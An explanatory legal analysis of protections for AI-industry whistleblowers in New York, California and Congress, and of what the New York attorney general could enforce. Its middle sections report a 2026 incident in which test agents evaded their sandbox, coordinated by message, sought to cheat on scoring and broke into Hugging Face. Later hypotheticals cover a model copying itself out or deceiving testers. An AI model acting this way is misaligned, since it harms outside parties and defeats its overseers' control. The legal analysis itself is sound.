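- an injunction, which is an order to stop the retaliation
- reinstatement in the same or an equivalent job, or "front pay" (money for future earnings) instead
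- full restoration of benefits and seniority
- compensation for lost wages, benefits and other remuneration
- payment of the worker's reasonable legal costs, including lawyers' fees
- a civil penalty of up to $10,000
- punitive damages, if the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton".

"Other remuneration" matters a lot in AI, where shares can be worth more than salary. A worker dismissed shortly before a large grant of shares could claim its value, but if the company were private, the two sides would probably dispute what the shares were worth. The list does not mention compensation for distress or a damaged reputation. The $10,000 penalty is too small to deter a frontier developer, since an engineer on $400,000 a year earns that much in less than two weeks, but punitive damages are a more serious threat.

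The employer has a complete defence if it acted for a reason other than the complaint, such as poor performance or a round of layoffs. Workers who have copied files are at greater risk, because the employer can argue that it dismissed them for taking confidential documents and would have done so even if they had not complained. Complaining anonymously can also weaken a worker's case, because an employer that never knew about a complaint cannot have dismissed someone for making it. Courts can order a worker to pay the employer's legal fees if the case had no basis in law or fact.

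Some workers may never reach a jury. Many US employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration, and federal law generally makes those clauses enforceable.

Section 740 lets the worker sue and doesn't mention the attorney general. James could still try to sue under Section 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business, by arguing that a pattern of retaliation qualifies. She did this in 2021, when she sued Amazon for dismissing one warehouse worker and giving another a final warning after they protested about its COVID precautions. An appellate court threw out her retaliation claims in 2022 because federal labour law displaced them. The survey *Employment Law* (2024) lists the holding among developments in New York employment law.

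That ruling may not stop James in an AI case, because the federal law governs workers who act together over their pay and conditions, and a researcher who reports a danger to the public is doing something different. Employees who sign a joint letter about safety at their own workplace would be closer to the Amazon protesters. But Section 63(12) suits patterns better than single cases, so James may not sue on behalf of a worker who is the only person their company has punished.

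### How the RAISE Act lost its employee protections

The first version of the RAISE Act would have given James a direct role. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its two sponsors, wrote in a memo that AI labs should do four things, including "not fire employees that flag risks", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill introduced on 27 March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have forbidden large developers and their contractors to stop employees from telling the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of "critical harm", or to retaliate against those who did. Critical harm meant, in short, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled.

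The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". It extended to corporate officers, and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A worker could ask a court for an injunction. The attorney general could sue for up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money would go to the employee.

The New York State Senate printed an amended version of the bill on 3 June that kept the employee section and added a duty to tell new employees about their rights. The next version, of 9 June, left the section out, and both houses passed that version on 12 June. These dates come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025) and MultiState's reporting that week. Governor Hochul signed the June text in December 2025. The rewritten act she signed in March 2026 has no employee section either, as the list of sections in the New York State Senate's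 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms.

Several published accounts of the RAISE Act's retaliation protections are wrong or out of date, and could badly mislead a worker who relied on them. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* tells businesses that the act includes safeguards against retaliation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly reports that the final act has none, but attributes their removal to the 2026 amendments, when they had been removed about nine months earlier. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* was right about the bill when it was published, but the section described in its headline never became law.

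MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) quotes Bores as saying that the section was removed because his office believed the New York Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it. He did not name Section 740 in the quoted words, but it is the obvious candidate.

He was largely right about ordinary employees who fear that a model will kill people. Section 740 already protected them, at companies of any size, and with better remedies than the bill offered. "Most" was therefore fair, but "if not all" went too far, because the bill would have added several things that Section 740 lacks. Workers could have gone straight to the attorney general without telling a supervisor. The bill would also have protected unpaid advisers and workers who feared a purely financial catastrophe. The danger would not have had to be "specific". James could have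 sued over a single act of retaliation, and the ban on preventing disclosure would have applied to confidentiality agreements as well as dismissals.

The final act leaves existing rights alone, so Section 740 still applies at frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no right for private individuals to sue, but it requires the state's new AI office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, which employees could presumably use. The office must review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public.

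### California's law and the federal bill

California's SB 53, unlike the final RAISE Act, protects some AI whistleblowers. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties.

| | Section 740 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force; current version since January 2022 | In force since January 2026 | Proposed |
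| Who has protection | Employees, former employees and individual contractors of private employers | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What the worker must reasonably believe | The employer is breaking a law, or its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The developer is breaking SB 53, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | Someone has broken federal law in connection with AI, failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or left AI technology open to theft |
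| Who may receive the report | A supervisor or any public body | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the worker, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Federal regulators and law enforcers, Congress, or a suitable person inside the company |
| Must the worker tell the employer first? | Usually, before going to a public body | No | No |
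| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Large frontier developers must have one | Not required |
| How the worker enforces it | Lawsuit within two years | Lawsuit, with legal fees if it succeeds | Complaint to the US Department of Labor, then a lawsuit if the department is slow |

SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly. A safety researcher at a frontier developer clearly qualifies, but an accountant there who comes across a hidden test result probably does not, and neither does a contractor. In New York, the accountant and the contractor could both use Section 740. California also has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. That law doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal, so it protects the accountant only if the hidden result points to something illegal.

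SB 53 is stronger than Section 740 in some ways for the workers it covers. The employer must give a worker who uses the internal channel monthly updates on the investigation. If a worker shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53, unlike Section 740, requires the employer to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

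The federal bill would be the most useful of the three for someone who moves between states or works remotely. It would entitle workers who win their claims to reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and employers could not use an arbitration clause to avoid it. But it was still a proposal in late 2026. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

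The whistleblower lawyers Ronickher and Rothberg criticise existing state laws for leaving workers to bear their losses. Section 740 addresses much of this by letting a court order the employer to pay lost wages, benefits and legal fees. But most of the listed remedies are at the court's discretion, and the worker bears the losses until the case ends. An engineer who loses a $400,000 job and wins after three years will have lived on savings or a lower salary in the meantime, and may find that the leading companies no longer want to hire her. Bores's explanation comes closest to a reply, but he was defending the range of conduct that the Labor Law covers and did not address who bears the losses during a case.

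### Rewards

Some whistleblower laws compensate for these risks by paying for information. New York's False Claims Act does so when someone has cheated the state or a local government out of money. The worker files a lawsuit on the government's behalf, and it stays secret while the attorney general decides whether to take it over. The worker gets between 15% and 25% of any money recovered if the state takes part, and between 25% and 30% if the worker carries on alone.

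The sums can be large because the act allows triple damages. Suppose an AI company sells a state agency a $10 million system by lying about its security tests, and the system is worthless. The state could recover $30 million, plus penalties, and an employee who filed the lawsuit could receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the state joined it. The reward goes to the person who files the lawsuit, so she would not receive it for filing a complaint through James's portal. Anyone who thinks they have such a case should see a lawyer before using the portal.

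Most AI safety complaints would not qualify under the False Claims Act, because the dangers they describe cost the state no money. The act also covers some large tax frauds, but these have little to do with AI safety. The RAISE Act lets James seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a person whose evidence made the case possible gets no share.

The federal SEC is the more likely source of a reward for AI workers. A company that hides a serious safety failure from its investors may be committing securities fraud, and the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The worker has to file with the SEC, but someone who goes to a state attorney general first can keep that earlier date by sending the SEC the same information within 120 days.

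### Four workers

An employee in New York City finds that her company has left users' private conversations in a database that anyone online can open. She emails her supervisor, who does nothing for three weeks, and she then files a complaint with James's office. The company dismisses her a month later. Her Section 740 case is close to ideal because she reasonably suspected a violation of the SHIELD Act, gave the company three weeks to fix a problem that should have taken an afternoon, and can prove with her email that it knew of her concerns. The company will probably say that it was cutting costs, and the result may depend on whether it also dismissed people who hadn't complained.

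**A contractor** tests models for the same company from her home in Brooklyn. If the company hired her directly and she has no employees of her own, Section 740 covers her, and ending her contract because she complained would be retaliation. Her position is much weaker if a staffing agency employs her, because the agency is then the most obvious "employer" but the dangerous practice is its client's. She could argue that the AI company also employs her because it directs her daily work. That argument sometimes succeeds in employment law, depending on who sets her hours, pay and tasks. She should check which company her contract is with before she complains.

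An engineer in San Francisco works for a company with millions of users in New York. The alert invites him to complain, and his information might help James bring a case, but Section 740 probably won't protect him. Courts generally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and he lives, works and would lose his job in California. The company's New York users are unlikely to change that. He would have to rely mainly on California law. If he suspects that the company is breaking the law, section 1102.5 protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", which could include James's office. If he is reporting a lawful but catastrophic danger, he needs SB 53, which covers him only if managing such risks is part of his job. SB 53 lists California's attorney general and federal authorities as recipients, but not New York's attorney general. The safer course is to report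 to California's attorney general first and let the two offices share the information.

The most difficult case is that of a researcher in New York who believes, as Coxon did, that her company is racing to build systems that nobody will be able to control. Her fear may be reasonable, and senior people at her company may share it. But Section 740 requires a "specific" danger, and a general expectation that AI will one day escape human control is hard to describe as specific. Moving to California wouldn't help, because SB 53 also requires a specific and substantial danger. The section that the legislature removed from the RAISE Act would have suited her better, because it required only reasonable cause to believe in an unreasonable or substantial risk.

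An employee can strengthen her claim to protection by reporting a particular practice and the danger it creates, rather than a broad prediction such as "This company could end the world". For example, she could report that the model copied itself to an outside server in last week's test and that her manager cancelled the investigation on Monday. She would usually still have to tell a supervisor first, because a catastrophe that may be years away is not "imminent". But if her managers have publicly acknowledged the danger and carried on, she can argue that they already know about it and will not correct it.

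From January 2027 she may also be able to rely on the other ground. The RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and will forbid materially misleading statements about those risks. If her company's framework commits it to investigating whenever a model copies itself, cancelling an investigation could violate state law. She would then need only a reasonable belief that the company had broken its own published rules, and would not have to convince a court that the catastrophe was likely.

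## The laws the attorney general can already enforce

Until the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the attorney general's office must rely on older laws to act on any tip from an AI worker. The most useful is Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law. The office can also use the SHIELD Act and Section 349 of the General Business Law, the state's main consumer protection statute, and it can try to use federal laws such as the CFAA. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of how these four laws apply, because investigators have published a lot about it and California's attorney general has already sued over it.

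### Section 63(12)

Section 63(12) applies to anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts", or shows "persistent fraud or illegality", in carrying on a business. Conduct counts as repeated if the company does it twice or if it "affects more than one person". A false claim about safety tests on a company's website would therefore qualify if it affected two customers. The sales manager who lied to a single bank is a harder case. Investigators would want to know whether he had told other customers the same thing, and the researcher who reported him may be able to name them.

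Fraud under this section includes concealment and suppression as well as outright lies, and New York courts ask whether a statement tends to deceive. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a customer believed the statement and lost money. This helps in cases about AI safety claims, because a bank that bought a model with a hidden security flaw may not have been harmed yet.

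"Illegality" means a violation of some other law. The attorney general can use Section 63(12) to sue a company that has broken another statute, even if that statute gives her no power to sue.

The most likely result of a good tip is a subpoena. Section 63(12) lets the office demand documents and question witnesses before it sues. A company can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but New York courts presume that the attorney general is acting in good faith. Since *La Belle Creole International v. Attorney-General* (1961), they have generally required the company to show that the material is plainly irrelevant to any proper inquiry. The office still needs some basis for its suspicion, and an insider's detailed complaint can supply it. Such a complaint also lets the office request specific documents, such as a test report dated 3 June, which leaves less room for argument over the subpoena's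 scope.

If the office wins, the judge can order the company to stop the conduct and compensate the people it harmed. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), New York's highest court confirmed that the judge can also make a defendant give up its profits. Section 63(12) sets no fines of its own, so any penalty must come from the law the company broke. The office has six years to sue, so a former employee's account of events in 2023 could still be useful.

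James has had mixed results with these powers. In August 2025 an appeals court left in place the finding of fraud she had won against Donald Trump and his business, but struck down the award of about half a billion dollars as an excessive fine. She lost a case against ExxonMobil in 2019, even though her office had investigated the company for about four years and had plenty of its documents. The judge found that she had not proved that Exxon misled investors about the costs of climate regulation.

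### Using a federal law in a state case

Case law supports the state officials who said that the office can act on violations of federal laws. In *People v. World Interactive Gaming Corp.* (1999), the attorney general used Section 63(12) against a Long Island company that ran an online casino through a subsidiary in Antigua. The judge found that the company had broken New York law and federal gambling statutes. Those statutes, like the CFAA, are criminal laws that federal prosecutors normally enforce. In *New York v. Feldman* (2002), a case about rigged stamp auctions, a federal judge in Manhattan also treated conduct that violates state or federal law as grounds for a claim under the section.

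Neither case involved the CFAA, and a company could argue that federal law bars a state claim. James lost her retaliation case against Amazon on that argument, but it would probably be weaker here. Congress gave one federal agency the main responsibility for the labour disputes in the Amazon case, but it has not done so for computer break-ins, and states have long had their own hacking laws. New York's Penal Law makes it a crime to knowingly use or access a computer without authorisation, so James could also base her case on a state offence and avoid the federal question.

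The most relevant part of the CFAA applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Other parts deal with damage, such as deleting files or disabling a service. A basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000. Victims can sue for losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

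James would seek the remedies in Section 63(12) rather than these, and she would have to prove the violation only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. But she would still have to prove every element of the offence, including intent. And the CFAA punishes people who enter other people's computers, not companies that protect their own badly.

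### What the SHIELD Act protects

The SHIELD Act covers the companies that the CFAA leaves out. It requires any business that holds New York residents' private information in electronic form, wherever the business is, to maintain reasonable safeguards. These include assessing risks in networks and software, testing the controls regularly, and detecting and responding to attacks. A business that discovers a breach must notify the affected residents within 30 days and must also tell the attorney general.

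The definition of private information is narrower than most people would expect. It covers information that identifies a person, combined with, for example, a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, a bank account number, biometric data or, since March 2025, medical information. It also covers a user name or email address together with the password for an online account. A leaked chatbot conversation would probably qualify if a named user described her cancer treatment in it, but probably not if she only discussed a holiday.

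Model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, do not qualify as private information. A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model could remove its safeguards and use it to attack hospitals, but the theft would not breach the SHIELD Act unless the thief also took private information. A lawyer might argue that weights contain private information if the model can recite someone's Social Security number from its training data, but that argument would be ambitious and would apply to few models.

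Only the attorney general can sue over poor safeguards, and the maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation. For knowingly or recklessly failing to notify people, a court can impose the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 per missing notice, with the per-notice total capped at $250,000. A large developer could easily afford that. A court order dictating how the company must secure its systems for years afterwards may be a bigger burden.

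### Section 349 and the FAIR Business Practices Act

Section 349 long prohibited only deceptive business practices, those likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters. The FAIR Business Practices Act, which James proposed and Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, added two more categories of prohibited practices. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) calls this the first major update to the law in 45 years. It took effect in February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

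A practice is "unfair" if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The definition does not require intent or false statements, so a company could act unfairly even while telling everyone exactly what it was doing.

A practice is "abusive" if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of, for instance, their lack of understanding of its "material risks". Suppose a company sells an AI agent to small accounting firms and knows from its own tests that the agent sometimes switches off security software. The accountants can't discover this themselves. If the company doesn't tell them, James could argue that it is taking unreasonable advantage of their ignorance of a material risk, and an employee with the test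 results would be her best source.

Under the new law, the attorney general no longer has to show that a practice was "consumer-oriented" or affected the public at large, as state courts had required. According to Orrick, she can now protect businesses and non-profits too, which matters when an AI company harms another technology company. Customers can still sue over deception, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive conduct. The maximum civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and a judge can also order restitution.

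### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards, in environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents got around these restrictions. They began exchanging messages, looked for ways to cheat on the test, and eventually broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws and user credentials they found online.

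In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

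The order of events matters for any legal case. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 5 July, after an outage, its security staff opened an incident, closed some of the routes and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the people leading that response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

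### Can a company intend what its agents do?

The agents plainly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission and obtained information. Under the CFAA, the difficult question is whether OpenAI did so "intentionally". OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and the METR report gives no reason to doubt that. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The CFAA requires intentional access but not malice, so someone who deliberately breaks into a computer out of curiosity still violates it.

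The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which concerned a much simpler program. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld his conviction, ruling that he needed to intend only the unauthorised access, not the harm. A person can therefore violate the CFAA through software that acts without further instructions. Morris, however, had designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to contain its agents.

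James could instead argue that the agents' intentions count as OpenAI's, just as an employee's intentions often count as the employer's. But the law usually treats software as a tool, and a tool has no intentions. Even if a judge accepted the comparison with employees, an employer is normally responsible only for acts that fall within the scope of the job and at least partly serve the employer. The agents were cheating on a test that OpenAI had set them, and an employee who burgled another firm to pass a training exam would probably be acting for himself.

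A claim based on what OpenAI's staff knew has better prospects. If a manager saw during those two and a half days that agents were inside another company's systems and let them carry on, the access would start to look intentional. US criminal law can also treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took active steps to avoid learning it. The published facts do not establish either. Staff who knew in May that agents had reached the internet did not necessarily know that agents would attack anyone, and even serious carelessness is not intention.

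The same defence would be weaker a second time. OpenAI now knows that its models can do this, and a company that repeated the test with the same weak barriers would have trouble calling the result a surprise. But knowing about a risk is different from wanting the outcome, and judges tend to read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is unclear. New York's own hacking offence would be similarly hard to apply because it requires the person to act "knowingly".

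### Residents' data, unfairness and false assurances

The SHIELD Act is a poor fit for the break-in. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that they had obtained "limited private data". Neither description suggests that the data included New Yorkers' medical or financial details. The credentials that the agents used come closer to the act's definition of private information because they opened online accounts, but a credential qualifies only if it combines a password with a user name or email address. The credentials' owners also may not have been New Yorkers.

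The SHIELD Act also puts its duty on the business that holds the information. For Hugging Face's customers, that is Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI has said that the events did not affect its own customers' data. A case against OpenAI under the act would therefore need evidence to the contrary, such as a log of agents reaching users' records while inside OpenAI's own network.

Section 349 looks more promising, especially the new ban on unfair practices. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, so James could argue that the injury occurred in her state. She no longer needs to show that the practice was aimed at consumers. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack through flaws it didn't know about. OpenAI would reply that testing dangerous abilities benefits everyone, and that it couldn't learn what a model can do without letting it try. James could answer that a properly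 sealed environment would have given the same benefit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* helps her, because it concludes that safeguards the company already used in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

The unfairness claim also has weak points. The definition is less than a year old, and a judge might hesitate to apply a consumer protection law to a laboratory experiment that went wrong. Section 349 covers business conducted "in this state", but OpenAI ran its tests elsewhere. The penalties would also be modest, totaling $3.5 million if a court treated each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation.

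James could avoid most of these problems by suing over what OpenAI said. If the company falsely assured customers that it tested models under close supervision, the assurance could be deceptive under section 349 and fraudulent under section 63(12). Neither claim requires her to explain an agent's state of mind or to find a New Yorker's data on a stolen server. The statement is already public, but she would also need evidence of how OpenAI actually supervised its tests, and most of that evidence isn't public.

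### What an insider could add

Outsiders know a lot about this incident largely because OpenAI chose to tell them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report from the company and a 91-page one from METR and Redwood Research, both published on 26 August. OpenAI set the period the outside team examined, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The team's remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's response.

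Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and praised its openness. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they wrote that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they said these agents were often unreliable. Their work is good evidence of how the models behaved, but it was not meant to establish what OpenAI's managers knew.

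An insider could provide information that bears directly on intention or deception. A member of the team that noticed the message board in May could say whom they told and whether anyone proposed stopping the tests. Someone who attended the meetings after the July outage could say whether managers discussed the risk to other companies before restarting. An employee who helped draft a public statement about safety might know that a colleague had objected to it as untrue. Investigators could check these accounts against emails and meeting notes.

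Even the sequence of discovery is in dispute. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. California's attorney general says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be partly true, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI's staff may have read about it. A security engineer who was on duty that weekend could probably settle the matter.

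### What California's powers have produced

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used powers much like those of James. He opened a formal investigation in September 2026, the same month as New York's alert. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that at a business conference on 30 September he called the subject "a top priority" and said his office was looking "very closely" at the two companies. He served a subpoena on OpenAI the same day, and his department announced it on 1 October in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026).

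Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and so covers conduct that New York divides between Section 63(12) and Section 349. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Polluting a river is a standard example.

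Bonta's account is much more critical of OpenAI than the company's own. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. He alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had robust monitoring and secure test environments. He also describes similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that were discovered later, including one on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The SHIELD Act would not protect that information unless it concerned New Yorkers.

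OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The public might not have learned of the others without Bonta's investigation. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents. If he is right, a state can compel a company to admit that a problem exists and still struggle to find out what happened. An employee who knew where the company kept its list of incidents would then be very valuable to investigators.

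OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. His point about other labs has some force as a matter of fairness, but it is a weaker legal defence, because competitors' similar problems do not usually excuse a company for misleading the public.

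Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and financial penalties. The penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Bonta could reach a far larger sum by counting differently, perhaps by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who saw them. The orders are still likely to matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, since they could affect how it tests every future model. In early December 2026, the case was less than three weeks old, and Bonta had not yet proved any of the allegations.

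New York may have an unannounced investigation of its own, though neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions one in reporting on California's lawsuit. New York may also belong to the 15-state coalition that pressed OpenAI for answers, but the opening summary from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office doesn't list the members. The Law360 headline *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* implies that another authority subpoenaed the company before Bonta did, possibly James's office.

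### Dangerous conduct that breaks none of these laws

Suppose an engineer reports that her company protects the weights of its most capable model so poorly that a foreign intelligence service could copy them. This may be one of the most dangerous security failures in the industry. But if the company hasn't misled customers or investors about its security, through false statements or silence, James would have no fraud to allege. The SHIELD Act doesn't apply because the weights contain no private information, and the CFAA would punish the thief, not the company.

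James's best hope would be the ban on unfair practices, because it covers conduct "likely to cause" substantial injury and she wouldn't have to wait for the theft. But New York's definition closely follows a federal one, and federal authorities have disagreed about what "likely" means there. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, and said that a practice can be likely to cause substantial injury even if the chance is low, provided the potential harm is large. A federal appeals court in Atlanta doubted this when it temporarily blocked the FTC's order, because it did not think "likely" could include something improbable. In 2018 the court threw out the order for a different reason, that it was too vague to enforce.

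Fears about advanced AI often have this form. A researcher may believe that a training run has a 3% chance of ending in disaster. That would be an appalling risk to take, but the disaster would not be "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word. James could sue over the risk under the FTC's reading but probably not under the Atlanta court's, and New York judges don't have to follow either one.

James might also be able to sue for public nuisance, a doctrine that Bonta's lawsuit will test in California. In 2021 she and two counties persuaded a Long Island jury to find the drug company Teva liable for a public nuisance over its part in the opioid crisis. But by then opioids had killed thousands of New Yorkers. In 2003 a state appeals court dismissed an earlier attorney general's nuisance case against gun manufacturers, partly because the harm was too remote from their lawful business of making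 and selling guns. An AI company that has not yet hurt anyone would rely heavily on that ruling.

Existing laws are even harder to apply to conduct that stays inside a company. A developer might train a model that deceives its testers, then keep using it for internal research without disclosing it publicly. There would be no misled customers and no victims to compensate. If an employee reported this in the autumn of 2026, the attorney general's office could start asking what the company had told its investors, but it would have little else to sue over unless the model left the company.

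## What the RAISE Act adds from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will count some deception by a model as a critical safety incident, so a developer that finds its model deceiving it may have to tell the state within 72 hours. The act will require companies that train the most powerful models to publish or report certain facts about the worst risks, and the largest of them must also keep the safety promises they publish. It still won't forbid a company to build or use a model that deceives it.

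### How the act changed after the governor signed it

Governor Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The legislature had already agreed with her to change the text. In her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, and Assemblymember Bores negotiated a compromise that took much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions.

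The amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it, so summaries written in 2025 describe a law that will never take effect. For example, a comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the act's scope as developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing, and its threshold for harm as 100 deaths. The final act bases its scope on revenue instead of computing costs, and sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries.

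The bill that both houses passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act has no such ban, and its maximum penalties are a tenth of those amounts.

### Which companies the act covers

The enacted text, published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in three months. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.

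A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has itself used or intends to use that much computing power. A company partway through its first very large training run therefore qualifies. A hospital that buys access to someone else's frontier model and a start-up that makes small adjustments to one do not qualify.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a technology giant therefore counts as large. Only revenue matters, so a research company that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing is not large, however dangerous its models are. A company that first passes $500 million during 2027 will not be large until 2028.

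The act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A San Francisco company whose chatbot New Yorkers use would probably meet that test. Accredited New York colleges are exempt when they do academic research.

### Which dangers count

The act's threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, is only half of its definition of a catastrophic risk. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

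- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out a lot of serious harm. If a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides over a year, these would count as separate incidents rather than a catastrophe. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a model that crashed the stock market could wipe out far more than $1 billion without meeting the definition. The act will do little about most of the economic risks James's alert mentioned. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

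The 72-hour reporting duty depends on a different term. A critical safety incident is any of these events:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
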